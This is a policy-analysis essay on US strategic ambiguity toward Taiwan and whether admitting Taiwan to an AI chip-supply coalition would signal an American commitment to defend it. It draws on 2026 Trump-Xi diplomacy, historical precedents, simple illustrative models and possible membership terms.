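Trump went back to refusing to say whether the US would defend Taiwan, at least at first. In a "60 Minutes" interview in November 2025, he said China had ruled out military action during his presidency. Fortune (2025) reported that the White House gave no details of when Xi or his officials had conveyed this.

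Trump and Xi then met three times in 2026:

| Meeting | Xi on Taiwan, by Beijing's account | The American side |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Mishandling the issue could lead to "clashes and even conflicts" | Trump: "I heard him out"; Secretary of State Marco Rubio: policy "unchanged" |
| Washington, September | The US should adhere to the "correct position" of opposing independence | The White House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan |
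| Shenzhen, November | The US should "do the right thing" | Trump said the US "does not support" independence, by Beijing's account |

The Beijing summit caused the most alarm in Taiwan. On the flight home, Trump said that the last thing the United States needed was a distant war (Madhani, Weissert and Mistreanu, 2026, *Trump weighs Taiwan arms package after summit aimed at steadying US-China ties*). In a Fox News interview he said of the Taiwanese, "they have somebody there now that wants to go independent", presumably meaning President Lai. He made the entrapment argument himself, saying they wanted a war because "they figure they have the United States behind them" (Fortune, 2026). Rubio, meanwhile, said it would be "a terrible mistake" for China to take Taiwan by force.

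Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called this a shift "from deterrence to dealmaking". In *Trump's dangerous Taiwan gamble* (Hass, 2026), he predicted that Beijing would respond to Trump's apparent sympathy by putting more pressure on Taipei. Wang Xiangwei, a former editor of the South China Morning Post, was much more positive. In *On Taiwan, the Trump-Xi summit offered more than optics* (Wang, 2026), he saw a turning point that laid the groundwork for more predictable relations.

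The September accounts differed most. Xi hoped that Washington would "adhere" to opposing Taiwanese independence, which implies that it already opposed it. The American fact sheet did not mention Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks*, 2026). It did describe the United States and China as allies in the Second World War. Taiwan protested that the ally had been the Republic of China, according to *Trump and Xi didn’t ‘talk much’ about Taiwan* (Chew, 2026). Trump told reporters that he and Xi had not talked about the island much and that Xi "understands very much how I feel".

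Washington has not moved from not supporting Taiwan's independence to opposing it. The difference matters because a government that does not support independence can stay neutral, whereas one that opposes it has promised to discourage it. Beijing could then invoke that promise against anything it labels independence, perhaps including a seat in an AI coalition. Trump came close in May when he said he was "not looking to have somebody go independent", although he also said "Nothing's changed", as DW reported. The best evidence is from November, when Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported the weaker wording, even though Chinese state media had every reason to report the stronger wording if Trump had used it.

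At the same meeting, Xi asked for closer communication on the safety risks of AI. By promoting Taiwan in an AI coalition, Washington would therefore risk some cooperation on AI as well as its broader relationship with Beijing.

### Arms in abeyance

Trump has changed American policy more through his handling of arms sales than through his statements. His administration authorised the record $11 billion package in December 2025, but it had not moved forward by mid-May. In January, Congress informally cleared a second package worth about $14 billion, including missiles, air defences and anti-drone weapons. That sale cannot advance until the White House formally notifies Congress. It was still waiting for Trump's approval on 19 November, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026).

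The administration says it is delaying arms sales to Taiwan because American forces need munitions for the war with Iran. Trump has given another reason, calling the sales a "very good negotiating chip" with China. The German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*, by Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk, counts this as the fourth major disruption in 21 years, after pauses in 2005–06, 2007–08 and 2011–15. Concern for relations with Beijing often lay behind those pauses too. But an open offer to bargain over the sales is harder to reconcile with the Taiwan Relations Act, which requires the president to judge arms sales solely by Taiwan's needs.

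Trump also said he had discussed the sales with Xi "in great detail". Analysts told Madhani and colleagues that the discussion might violate the Six Assurances, although the assurance about consulting Beijing is worded in the past tense. *Trump backs 'Six Assurances' to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline* (Sim, 2026) reports that in June the senior American diplomat Michael DeSombre said Trump supported the assurances but gave no date for the sale.

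It is also unclear what Trump could get in return. Hass points out that Beijing thinks Washington already promised to reduce the sales in the 1982 communiqué, so it will not offer anything for the same concession now. Glaser and Munk add that China now sees the hold as proof that it can influence the timing of sales, and that the longer the hold lasts, the angrier Beijing will be when it ends. In September, analysts thought Washington might wait because Trump and Xi were due to meet twice more in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026). Only one of those meetings had taken place by early December.

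The hold on arms suggests that a seat in an AI coalition would be weak evidence that the US would defend Taiwan. If a president will bargain over arms, the firmest American duty to Taiwan, Beijing has little reason to treat a signature on the coalition's non-binding declaration as evidence that he would go to war.

The United States still formally declines to say whether it would defend Taiwan, but people now interpret that silence differently. Jacques deLisle calls the result "an unstrategic ambiguity" in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026). Ambiguity is supposed to make each side fear the outcome it likes least, but remarks that change from one interview to the next mostly leave people guessing about the speaker. DeLisle advises against reading too much into developments that may not last, which seems sensible given how quickly Biden's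 pledges expired.

### The case for a promise

In September 2020, Richard Haass and David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations opened the current round of the older debate in *Foreign Affairs*. (This Sacks is not the investor who advised Trump on AI.) They argued that ambiguity had "run its course" because it was unlikely to deter a more assertive China with a much stronger military. They wanted the United States to say explicitly that it would respond to any Chinese use of force against Taiwan. They thought it could do this while keeping the one-China policy and still not supporting independence.

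Matthew Turpin makes the most developed recent version of the case in Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait*. When Washington settled on ambiguity, he argues, China was a partner against the Soviet Union and could not have crossed the strait against serious resistance, so vagueness about American intentions carried little risk. Beijing may now have a good option to attack. To be deterred, it must believe both that American forces can defeat an attack and that American leaders will accept the losses. Ambiguity deliberately leaves the second in doubt, and Chinese leaders who already think democracies are soft may wishfully assume that the United States would not accept the losses.

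One objection to clarity is that a promise is worth little without the forces to keep it, as The Diplomat's *‘Strategic Clarity’ Won’t Solve the United States’ Taiwan Dilemma* (2020) argued. A president who promised alone also might not be believed. According to Lawfare's *Taiwan, “Strategic Clarity” and the War Powers*, fighting a major war without Congress is so politically risky that Congress would have to make its own position clear too. *‘Strategic Clarity’ on Taiwan Is Clearly Mad* objects that clarity would give the United States a large new commitment that Beijing would still not believe.

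Turpin can accept the first two of these, since he wants more forces in the Pacific and leaders who use political capital to persuade the public. The third is harder to answer. If Beijing doubts that the United States would make the sacrifices needed to keep its promise, repeating the promise more plainly may not help.

Neither Turpin nor Haass and Sacks discuss an AI coalition. Their reasoning implies that a seat would be a poor substitute for a promise to defend Taiwan, because it would annoy Beijing without settling whether the United States would fight. A seat could still help their case, because a president who admitted Taiwan to an AI project would have to explain why Taiwan matters, which Turpin wants Americans to hear. Turpin also wants a collective security framework covering Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines. He might welcome a technology coalition as a first step, and Beijing would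 probably notice that it could become one.

### The case for assurances

Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen replied to advocates of strategic clarity in *Taiwan and the True Sources of Deterrence* (2023). They start from Thomas Schelling's point that the threat "one more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person also believes he won't be shot if he stops. If Beijing thinks it will lose Taiwan permanently whether or not it attacks, a stronger threat gives it no reason to hold back.

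They want Washington to improve its military position while convincing Beijing that it will benefit from restraint. Washington would therefore not support independence or restore anything like its old alliance with Taipei, and it would accept any settlement that the two sides reach peacefully. They criticise American statements implying that Taiwan is too strategically valuable ever to join China. Glaser had earlier argued that if China refrained from force, Washington should not "return to its past defense treaty with Taipei" (quoted in Taipei Times, 2023).

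A case from the early 2000s supports their concern about Taipei, though not conclusively. In April 2001 President George W. Bush said the United States would do "whatever it took" to help Taiwan defend itself. In Wang's account, this emboldened Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, who later pushed for a referendum on buying missile defences if Beijing kept its missiles aimed at the island. After private warnings failed, Bush stood beside China's premier in December 2003 and publicly opposed any unilateral decision "by either China or Taiwan" to change the status quo. Chen faced an election the following March, so he had reasons to call a referendum whatever Bush had said. But Bush evidently found he had to take back some of the support he had given.

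The weak point of the assurance argument is that assurances are as hard to believe as threats. For decades, Beijing has watched Washington insist that nothing had changed while it added laws, arms and official contacts. Turpin would add that China has broken its side of the bargain by building up its forces and coercing Taiwan almost daily, so new American assurances would reward China for doing so.

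By this reasoning, Washington's justification for giving Taiwan a seat in an AI coalition would matter more than the seat itself, though Glaser, Weiss and Christensen do not draw that inference. Washington could admit Taiwan as an economy with a large chip industry, on terms like those of the WTO, without ruling out peaceful unification. But if it said that the free world's AI depended on keeping Taiwan's factories out of Chinese hands, Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington would resist unification even if Taiwan's voters chose it.

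*Cross-Strait crossroads* (Hass, Blanchette and colleagues, 2026) summarises Glaser's more recent proposal that Washington organise a group of countries to discourage Beijing from using force and to help one another withstand Chinese economic pressure. An AI coalition could help its members withstand that pressure without also taking on the task of discouraging an attack.

### When does ambiguity work?

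The political scientists Brett Benson and Emerson Niou formally modeled strategic ambiguity in *Comprehending Strategic Ambiguity*, a paper from the early 2000s. Their model has three players. Washington wants to restrain both Beijing and Taipei, and each of them weighs how likely the United States is to fight. A much simplified game of this kind, with invented numbers, shows where the camps disagree.

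As in the earlier model, *q* is the probability of American intervention, *B* is Beijing's gain from an unopposed attack, *C* is its loss if the United States fights, and *S* is the value it places on peace. Rearranging the earlier condition, Beijing holds back if

*q* ≥ (*B* − *S*) ÷ (*B* + *C*)

Now suppose that *S* is 0 if Taiwan keeps the status quo and −100 if it declares independence. With *B* = 100 and *C* = 200, Beijing accepts the status quo if *q* is at least 100 ÷ 300, about 0.33. It tolerates an independent Taiwan only if *q* is at least 200 ÷ 300, about 0.67. Between those values, Beijing attacks only if Taiwan declares independence. Assuming that Taipei prefers the status quo to a war, it does not declare independence and Beijing does not attack, so ambiguity keeps the peace in this range.

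| | Lowest *q* that protects a quiet Taiwan | *q* at which Taipei could safely declare independence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| China's military improves, so *C* falls to 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Beijing values the status quo less, so *S* falls to −40 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

The second row is the world that Haass, Sacks and Turpin describe. If *q* is 0.4, ambiguity kept the peace in the starting case but no longer does. A firmer promise is also safer than it used to be, because Taipei knows that Beijing would fight over independence unless American intervention was certain. The third row is what Glaser, Weiss and Christensen fear. The military balance is unchanged, but 0.4 is again too low, and the band in which ambiguity works has shrunk from a third of the scale to a fifth.

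Suppose a seat in the coalition raised *q* from 0.4 to 0.43. In the starting case, this increase would be harmless and slightly useful. In the second row, it would be far too small to restore deterrence. If the seat also caused the fall in *S* shown in the third row, joining would move Taiwan from safety into danger.

A conditional promise would do better than ambiguity in this game. Washington could make *q* very high for an unprovoked attack and very low after a declaration of independence, which would restrain both sides in every row. Most proposals for clarity are conditional. Pak (2026), in *David Sacks Interview*, defines the pledge as applying "in the face of Chinese aggression". But such a promise needs an agreed definition of provocation, and Beijing's is very broad. An AI coalition would be an awkward case, because Washington could hardly invite Taiwan to join and then withdraw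 its protection on the grounds that joining was a provocation.

The game also assumes that Beijing and Taipei share one estimate of *q*. Ambiguity works best when their estimates differ, with Beijing expecting the United States to intervene and Taipei fearing it won't. The worst combination is a confident Taipei and a doubtful Beijing, which a coalition seat could produce if Taiwanese politicians presented it as a guarantee while Chinese officials dismissed it as publicity.

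### The case for staying out

Jennifer Kavanagh, in Brookings' *A strategy for staying out*, thinks the others should first ask whether intervention would be worth it, before asking how to make it believable. She concludes that it would not be. She expects a war to kill tens or hundreds of thousands on each side and perhaps to turn nuclear. In her view, Taiwan is useful to the United States but not necessary for its security or prosperity. She would replace ambiguity with an explicit policy of not fighting, and hand responsibility for Taiwan's defence to Taipei by 2030. Washington would keep selling arms in the meantime. Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute reaches a similar conclusion about fighting, summarised in the institute's *Preventing Taiwan War* (2025).

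Chips are the hardest part of Kavanagh's case. She grants that losing Taiwan's output would be a serious blow, but China also depends on TSMC, and American companies own the designs and software behind the most advanced chips. She therefore expects the United States to recover faster than China. She cites an industry estimate that the United States should be able to make about 30% of the most advanced chips by 2032.

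That comparison is weaker for AI than for the economy as a whole. Export controls limit how many leading-edge chips Chinese laboratories can buy, and American laboratories use far more of them, so a shutdown would set the American ones back further even if they recovered sooner. If the next few years matter most for AI, a recovery in the 2030s might come too late. This does not show that a war would be worth fighting, since a war would probably destroy the factories.

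Participants in the workshops behind *Cross-Strait crossroads* raised a different objection. If Taiwan is not worth the risk of war with a nuclear power, the same logic might apply to Japan or the Philippines, and those who favour staying out need to explain where that logic stops. They also discussed a possible spiral. Polls show that Taiwanese support for defence spending and armed resistance depends on expecting American help. If that expectation falls, Taiwan prepares less, becomes harder to defend, and gives Washington still less reason to help.

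Kavanagh does not discuss an AI coalition either. Her argument seems to allow Taiwan a commercial seat if the United States said plainly that the seat carried no military promise, kept staff and equipment off the island, and continued moving chip production home. She worries that American forces could end up in a war through inertia, or because China struck them on nearby bases. A data centre in Taiwan would add to that risk. She also proposes a grand bargain in which Beijing would reduce its military pressure, and Taiwan's seat would be an obvious concession for Beijing to request from Washington.

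### What the evidence can settle

Hass and colleagues think that defenders of clarity and defenders of ambiguity disagree mainly about how Beijing interprets American signals, and that the argument will continue until someone has better evidence. None of the five policy papers they commissioned recommended leaving American policy exactly as it is.

Expert surveys are the most direct attempt to find out what Beijing assumes. CSIS surveyed 64 experts in August and September 2022, just after Pelosi's visit, and they generally thought Beijing already assumed the United States would intervene. If they were right, a promise to defend Taiwan or a seat in the coalition would add little to what Beijing already assumes. In a second survey in late 2023, 52 American and 35 Taiwanese experts were more confident that Washington would respond to an invasion than to a blockade. But these surveys record what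 outsiders believe about Chinese leaders, and experts who read the same Chinese statements can all be wrong in the same way. The first survey also took place between Biden's third and fourth pledges to defend Taiwan, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing has assumed since Trump's remarks in 2026.

Polls in Taiwan suggest that American actions elsewhere can outweigh American statements about defending the island. In an October 2021 Taiwanese Public Opinion Foundation poll, 65% of respondents believed the United States would send troops if China attacked. In March 2022, after the United States had declined to send troops to Ukraine, only 34.5% did, even though Biden had by then said twice that he would defend Taiwan. A coalition seat is unlikely to win back nearly that much confidence.

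The polls are less clear about whether a stronger American commitment would make Taiwan reckless. Long-running surveys at National Chengchi University in Taipei find that only around one person in twenty wants independence as soon as possible, which suggests the danger is small. But in Niou's Taiwan National Security Survey, a large majority favours independence if it would *not* lead to a Chinese attack, and only a minority does if it would. Fear of war therefore explains much of Taiwan's caution, and a guarantee that removed that fear might make Taiwan less cautious.

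Americans are divided over using force to defend Taiwan. In a 2021 Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey, 52% supported using US troops if China invaded. A year later, when the Council offered a list of possible responses, 40% supported sending troops, while 62% supported using the navy to prevent a blockade. The drop in support for sending troops is hard to interpret because the question format changed. Still, Biden's pledges had clearly not produced a solid majority for a ground war, the kind of backing that Turpin and *Lawfare* say a credible promise needs.

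*The First Battle of the Next War* (CSIS, 2023) reports 24 runs of a war game in which China invades Taiwan in 2026. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, but they lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, and thousands of Americans died. When Taiwan fought alone, it lost. The results suggest that American intervention would matter a great deal, though they depend heavily on the use of bases in Japan. They cannot show whether ambiguity deters an attack, because every game began after Beijing had decided to invade.

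The past five years offer a rough, badly controlled test of both approaches. Biden's promises did not prevent the exercises of August 2022, but Pelosi's visit makes it impossible to isolate the effect of those promises. Trump's doubts have not led to the surge in pressure that Hass predicted, at least in the air, where Chinese activity has roughly halved. But flights were already down before the Beijing summit, and coastguard activity has risen since. Beijing may be holding back its aircraft because it thinks Washington is wavering and wants to encourage that, or because it hopes to keep the arms package on hold. In either case, suddenly raising Taiwan's status in an AI coalition could end the lull, and it would still be unclear whether ambiguity had been keeping the peace.

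## Can Taiwan be admitted, or left out, without a signal about its defence?

Leaving Taiwan out of an AI coalition could make it look expendable, even though doing so would give Beijing nothing new to object to. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a coalition meant to secure the chip supply has an obvious reason to include it. If Washington kept it out anyway, Beijing might infer that the United States cared more about good relations with China than about Taiwan, or expected to manage without the island before long.

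Critics of American policy made much the same argument after the Korean War broke out. It is worth testing because some Soviet records are now public.

### Acheson's line

In a speech on Asia policy on 12 January 1950, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson described a "defensive perimeter" running from the Aleutian Islands through Japan and the Ryukyu Islands to the Philippines (*Excerpts from Acheson's Speech to the National Press Club*, 1950). It excluded South Korea and Taiwan. Acheson said of such places that "no person can guarantee these areas against military attack", and that their people would have to resist first and then rely on the United Nations.

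North Korea invaded South Korea less than six months after Acheson's speech. Dwight Eisenhower, running for president in 1952, blamed the speech. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Did Dean Acheson Unintentionally Encourage the Start of the Korean War?* (2026) recounts Acheson's reply that Australia and New Zealand had also been outside the perimeter and nobody had attacked them.

The Soviet records mostly support Acheson. Matray (2002), in *Dean Acheson's Press Club Speech Reexamined*, finds only one released document in which communist leaders discussed the speech. On 17 January, two senior Soviet officials, Vyacheslav Molotov and Andrei Vyshinsky, went over it with Mao Zedong in Moscow, and they talked about China without mentioning Korea. The same day, Kim Il Sung pleaded with the Soviet ambassador for permission to attack, without mentioning the speech. In April, Stalin told Kim that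 conditions had improved because the communists had won in China, Moscow and Beijing had signed an alliance, and the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb. Matray concludes that the speech had "no perceptible impact" on the events that led to war.

Some evidence suggests that Acheson's speech may have influenced Stalin. The Hoover Institution emphasises the timing, since Stalin gave Kim a general approval on 30 January, less than three weeks after the speech, though Matray reads that message as only an offer to help and to meet. A former Soviet official told historians decades later that Stalin had studied the speech carefully and that it influenced him. Stalin also cited "information coming from the United States" that the mood there was against interfering. But the historian Kathryn Weathersby, interviewed by American RadioWorks, thinks Stalin had changed his mind at the very start of January,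 before Acheson spoke. She suspects that he had learned from a spy about NSC-48, the secret policy paper behind the speech.

If Weathersby is right, the public omission mattered little compared with the American policy itself. Stalin could also see that American troops had left South Korea in 1949. The closest equivalents for Taiwan today are the frozen arms package and President Trump's doubts about fighting a distant war. Beijing can learn more from these than it could from a list of signatories.

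Kim (2011), in *Stalin’s Korean U-Turn*, goes further and argues that Stalin may have wanted the United States to enter the war, because fighting in Asia would distract it from Europe. In that case a firmer promise to South Korea would not have deterred him. But one of the main sources for this view is a telegram Stalin sent two months after the invasion, when he had reason to present an unwelcome American intervention as part of his plan.

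In the speech, an American official publicly declined to guarantee Taiwan. Mao, the leader most interested in taking the island, suspected that the United States planned to occupy it. He asked Molotov whether the speech might be a smokescreen for an occupation, and Molotov agreed that it might.

Mao was wrong about the plan but right not to rely on the perimeter. Within days of North Korea's attack, the United States went to war for South Korea and sent its navy to protect Taiwan. A Chinese planner who knows this history has little reason to treat Taiwan's exclusion from a supply-chain group as a promise that the United States would stay out of a war.

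Acheson may not have meant to give such a promise. Washington also worried that South Korea might attack the North, and the historian Callum McDonald, whom Matray quotes, called the speech "an exercise in ambiguity, designed to restrain both sides", which amounts to dual deterrence.

### The framework that left Taiwan out

President Biden launched the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework with 12 other countries on 23 May 2022. Taiwan had asked to join, and many members of Congress supported its request. Madhani and Boak (2022) reported in *Taiwan left out of Biden's new Indo-Pacific pact* that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had confirmed before the launch that Taiwan would not be part of it. Sullivan said that the United States wanted to deepen its economic partnership with Taiwan separately, according to the Inquirer's *Taiwan excluded from Biden’s initial Asian economic talks*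 (2022).

The American Action Forum's *White House's New Initiative with Taiwan Falls Short* notes that the Biden administration never explicitly gave a reason for leaving Taiwan out of the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF). Two Taiwanese analysts thought Washington feared that including Taiwan would make the framework look like an anti-China coalition and put off other countries (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's exclusion from IPEF based on geopolitical factors* (2022)). This seems plausible, because the partners listed in Steptoe's *The Biden Administration Announces the Launch of Negotiations* (2022) include Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, none of which wants to take sides against China.

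On the day the framework was launched in Tokyo, Biden said there that the United States would get involved militarily to defend Taiwan, so it would have been odd for Beijing to conclude from Taiwan's omission that he had abandoned the island. Nine days later, Washington and Taipei softened the omission further by announcing a bilateral trade initiative, which covered 11 areas according to Steptoe's *The Launch of the US-Taiwan Initiative on 21st Century Trade* (2022). Pelosi's visit to Taiwan that August makes it impossible to trace any later effect of the omission on Beijing.

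Washington has handled Pax Silica similarly, leaving Taiwan off the list of signatories and signing a bilateral statement with it instead. In the statement, the two sides promise cooperation "in close coordination with the Pax Silica signatories", according to Focus Taiwan. At first the omission signalled little about Taiwan's defence. Only seven countries signed at the launch, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), and Canada, whose defence by the United States was not in doubt, was a guest contributor like Taiwan (Chen, Wu and Gorin, in *US Says Pax Silica May Add New Partners in Early 2026*).

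Taiwan's omission is more noticeable now that Pax Silica has 25 signatories, and this time the president's remarks do not offset it. Chatham House's *Trump’s approach to Taiwan could jeopardize its future* (2026) warned after the May summit that his comments could erode trust among America's allies. Those allies might well interpret Taiwan's continued absence in light of them.

### How much could Beijing learn?

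As with sunk costs, a decision about membership is evidence of American intentions only if a government that would fight for Taiwan would decide differently from one that wouldn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much. Suppose Beijing starts by putting the probability that the United States would fight at 0.4, and suppose that a government willing to fight would admit Taiwan with probability 0.4, compared with 0.3 for an unwilling one. After admission, Beijing's estimate becomes

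(0.4 × 0.4) ÷ (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 0.47

The other rows of the table use the same formula, again with invented numbers. The last row is a separate case that also starts from 0.4.

| What Washington does | Probability if it would fight | Probability if it wouldn't | Beijing's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits Taiwan | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Quietly leaves Taiwan out | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
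| Offers a seat, then withdraws it under pressure from Beijing | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

If admitting Taiwan would raise Beijing's estimate of the probability that the US would defend it, leaving Taiwan out must lower that estimate at least slightly. The two resulting estimates, weighted by how likely each choice is, must average to Beijing's starting estimate of 0.4. Neither choice is neutral unless a US government that would defend Taiwan and one that would not are equally likely to admit it.

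Withdrawing an offer does much more damage than never making one, because a government that meant to fight would rarely withdraw it. Washington would therefore be wise to settle the terms privately before announcing an offer. It could also make admission less of a signal by designing a form of membership that a government with no intention of fighting would accept as readily as one that meant to fight. In the example, raising the probability that the former would accept from 0.3 to 0.4 would leave Beijing's estimate unchanged.

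### Terms that keep defence out

Nobody appears to have published a membership agreement designed for this purpose, but several features could help.

Washington could start with a one-sentence disclaimer stating that membership neither creates nor reduces any obligation to provide military help. Nobody could then accuse the United States of breaking a promise if it stayed out of a war. The words "nor reduces" would protect the treaties that Japan and others already have. The disclaimer would have to apply to every member, because one that mentioned only Taiwan would repeat what may have been Acheson's mistake. It would do the project little harm beyond making some negotiations awkward.

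Beijing might dismiss the disclaimer, as Mao dismissed Acheson's speech. *Trump's Taiwan Gamble* argues that the stability of strategic ambiguity depends on a fairly predictable relationship between what Washington signals and what it does. A disclaimer needs the same predictability. Because no disclaimer can remove America's need for chips, politicians in Taipei could tell voters that this need was the real guarantee and the disclaimer was legal boilerplate.

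The members could also leave security language out of their agreement. Two published versions of the Pax Silica Declaration show what this might involve. The one in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* refers to control by "countries or entities of concern" and to the practices of "third countries". The official text in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration* (2025) has neither phrase, but both versions refer to "economic and national security cooperation". Without that reference, Taipei would find it harder to cite the declaration as grounds for help during a blockade, and other governments would have less reason to expect such help.

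Milder wording would give governments a weaker basis for joint export controls, which they usually justify on security grounds. It also might not persuade Beijing. Asia Times observes that the declaration never names China but is clearly aimed at it.

Keeping project sites and foreign staff out of Taiwan would do more to avoid a signal about its defence, because it would remove the physical tripwire. Belfield and Forethought would both put the data centres elsewhere anyway. The project would mainly lose the convenience of working beside TSMC's engineers and suppliers. But the United States would still depend on Taiwan's factories, so Beijing could reasonably doubt that moving the project's sites had changed much.

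Taiwan Insight's *Between the Two Summits* (2026) argues that TSMC's expansion abroad may make Taiwan "easier to support without making it necessary to defend". Washington could regard that as a success, but Taiwanese voters could see it as the first stage of abandonment.

An easy exit would let the United States leave before a partner could entrap it, and would limit the damage to its reputation if it left in peacetime. But partners would be slower to pay for a supercomputer if the supplier of its chips, or the government running it, could leave at short notice. The exit would also be hardest to use in a crisis, when it mattered most. If Washington left while Chinese forces were gathering near Taiwan, others would take it as a decision not to fight, just as they would if it evacuated American engineers. Beijing might therefore expect Washington to stay, and Taipei might see little value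 in a seat it could lose so easily.

Fixed terms would be a partial remedy. If every membership expired after, say, three years, letting one lapse would be less dramatic than withdrawing, but Beijing would know when to apply pressure. Another option is a rule that suspends shared work for any member at war. No government would have to decide during a crisis, but a blockade without shooting might not trigger the rule, and Beijing could shut down the project by attacking.

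The remaining choice is to give every member the same terms, whether or not it has a defence treaty with the United States. Taiwan's membership would then be a weaker sign that the United States would defend it. The current membership is already mixed enough to show that a seat need not mean protection. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists American treaty allies, countries without such treaties, such as India, and Kazakhstan, which has a defence treaty with Russia.

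Identical terms would make the project less flexible, because it could not give its closest allies deeper access to models or secrets without creating tiers. Members could also undermine the terms by how they talked about them. If Japanese ministers presented the coalition as part of Japan's alliance with the United States, for example, Beijing could argue that Taiwan had joined part of an alliance, and hopeful politicians in Taipei could say the same.

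Identical terms and sites outside Taiwan seem the most useful of these choices, because Beijing can check both for itself but has to take a disclaimer on trust.

### What the other members risk

Japan has already faced consequences because Beijing decided that it might fight for Taiwan. On 7 November 2025 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese naval blockade of the island could be a "survival-threatening situation". Japanese law allows the country's forces to help an ally in such a situation, even if nobody has attacked Japan. *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (Johnson and Yoshida, 2026) reports that Takaichi was the first sitting prime minister to describe a specific case. She described when Japan could act but did not promise that it would.

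Beijing reimposed a ban on Japanese seafood, warned its citizens not to visit Japan, and restricted exports of rare earths and dual-use goods. China's exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tons in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tons in the same months of 2026. Shipments of dysprosium and terbium oxides, which manufacturers need for high-performance magnets, almost stopped. Lithuania had suffered because it was small and China could do without its goods. Japan's economy is far larger, but Beijing could still hurt it by withholding materials that are hard to buy elsewhere.

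The punishment has not made Japan give in. Takaichi won a landslide election in February 2026, as ChinaFile's *Is There An Off-Ramp for China and Japan?* (2026) notes, and she has not retracted her remarks. Japanese companies are not rushing to leave China either. In a PwC Japan survey that October, 49% planned to maintain their operations there, up from 39% a year earlier.

Reassurance has not worked either. After the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Takaichi said that Japan's position on Taiwan had not changed since 1972 and declined to discuss hypothetical scenarios. Global Times' *Time for Takaichi to retract her erroneous ‘survival-threatening situation’ remarks* (2026) accused her of evading the question. Xinhua's *China says Japanese authorities fail to correct wrongdoings* (2026) reported that two weeks earlier a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had said her original remarks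 signalled a possible military intervention and that Japan still had to correct them. A disclaimer might work better if it were written before anyone had mentioned a war.

Japan signed the Pax Silica Declaration only five weeks after Takaichi spoke, but Beijing has cited her remarks and what it calls Japan's "remilitarization" to justify its measures, not the coalition. It punished Japan for talk of fighting for Taiwan, which signing a supply-chain declaration does not require of any member.

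Membership risks inviting such talk. Once Taiwan had joined, any legislator or reporter in a member country could ask the government whether it would defend a fellow member. A leader who answered as frankly as Takaichi did could expose the country to years of retaliation. A shared disclaimer would help even if Beijing doubted it, because every leader could give the same bland answer.

Some members would find that answer harder to give than others. Japan hosts American forces, and its nearest island is about 120 km from Taiwan. The Philippines lets American forces use bases in northern Luzon, near Taiwan, and is the proposed site of a Pax Silica hub. In Bulatlat's *‘We don’t talk about Taiwan’* (2026), the Philippine commentator Girard Mariano Lopez argues that Taiwan is one of the reasons for both the coalition and the growing American presence. Moving project sites out of Taiwan could therefore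 shift some of the exposure to the countries that host them.

Pressure can also work by keeping other governments away. Palau, which recognises Taiwan, invited Taiwan's foreign minister to events around a Pacific leaders' summit in August 2026 and seated him in the same row as China's envoy at the opening ceremony. The envoy told reporters that there would "always be consequences" for Taiwan, though he denied making a threat. Several Pacific leaders missed the summit, and analysts suspected that Beijing had pressed some of them to stay away, according to *China warns of 'consequences' for Taiwan* (Graham-McLay, 2026). Others had announced in advance that they were ill or busy at home, so it is unclear how much the pressure achieved.

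If Washington kept dealing with Taiwan bilaterally, the other members would avoid most of this risk because they would not have to sign anything alongside Taiwan. But Taiwan would then have a special arrangement with the one country that might fight for it, which identical terms are meant to avoid. Giving the other members a larger part in admitting Taiwan would make its seat look less like an American promise, but it would also give Beijing more reason to put pressure on them.
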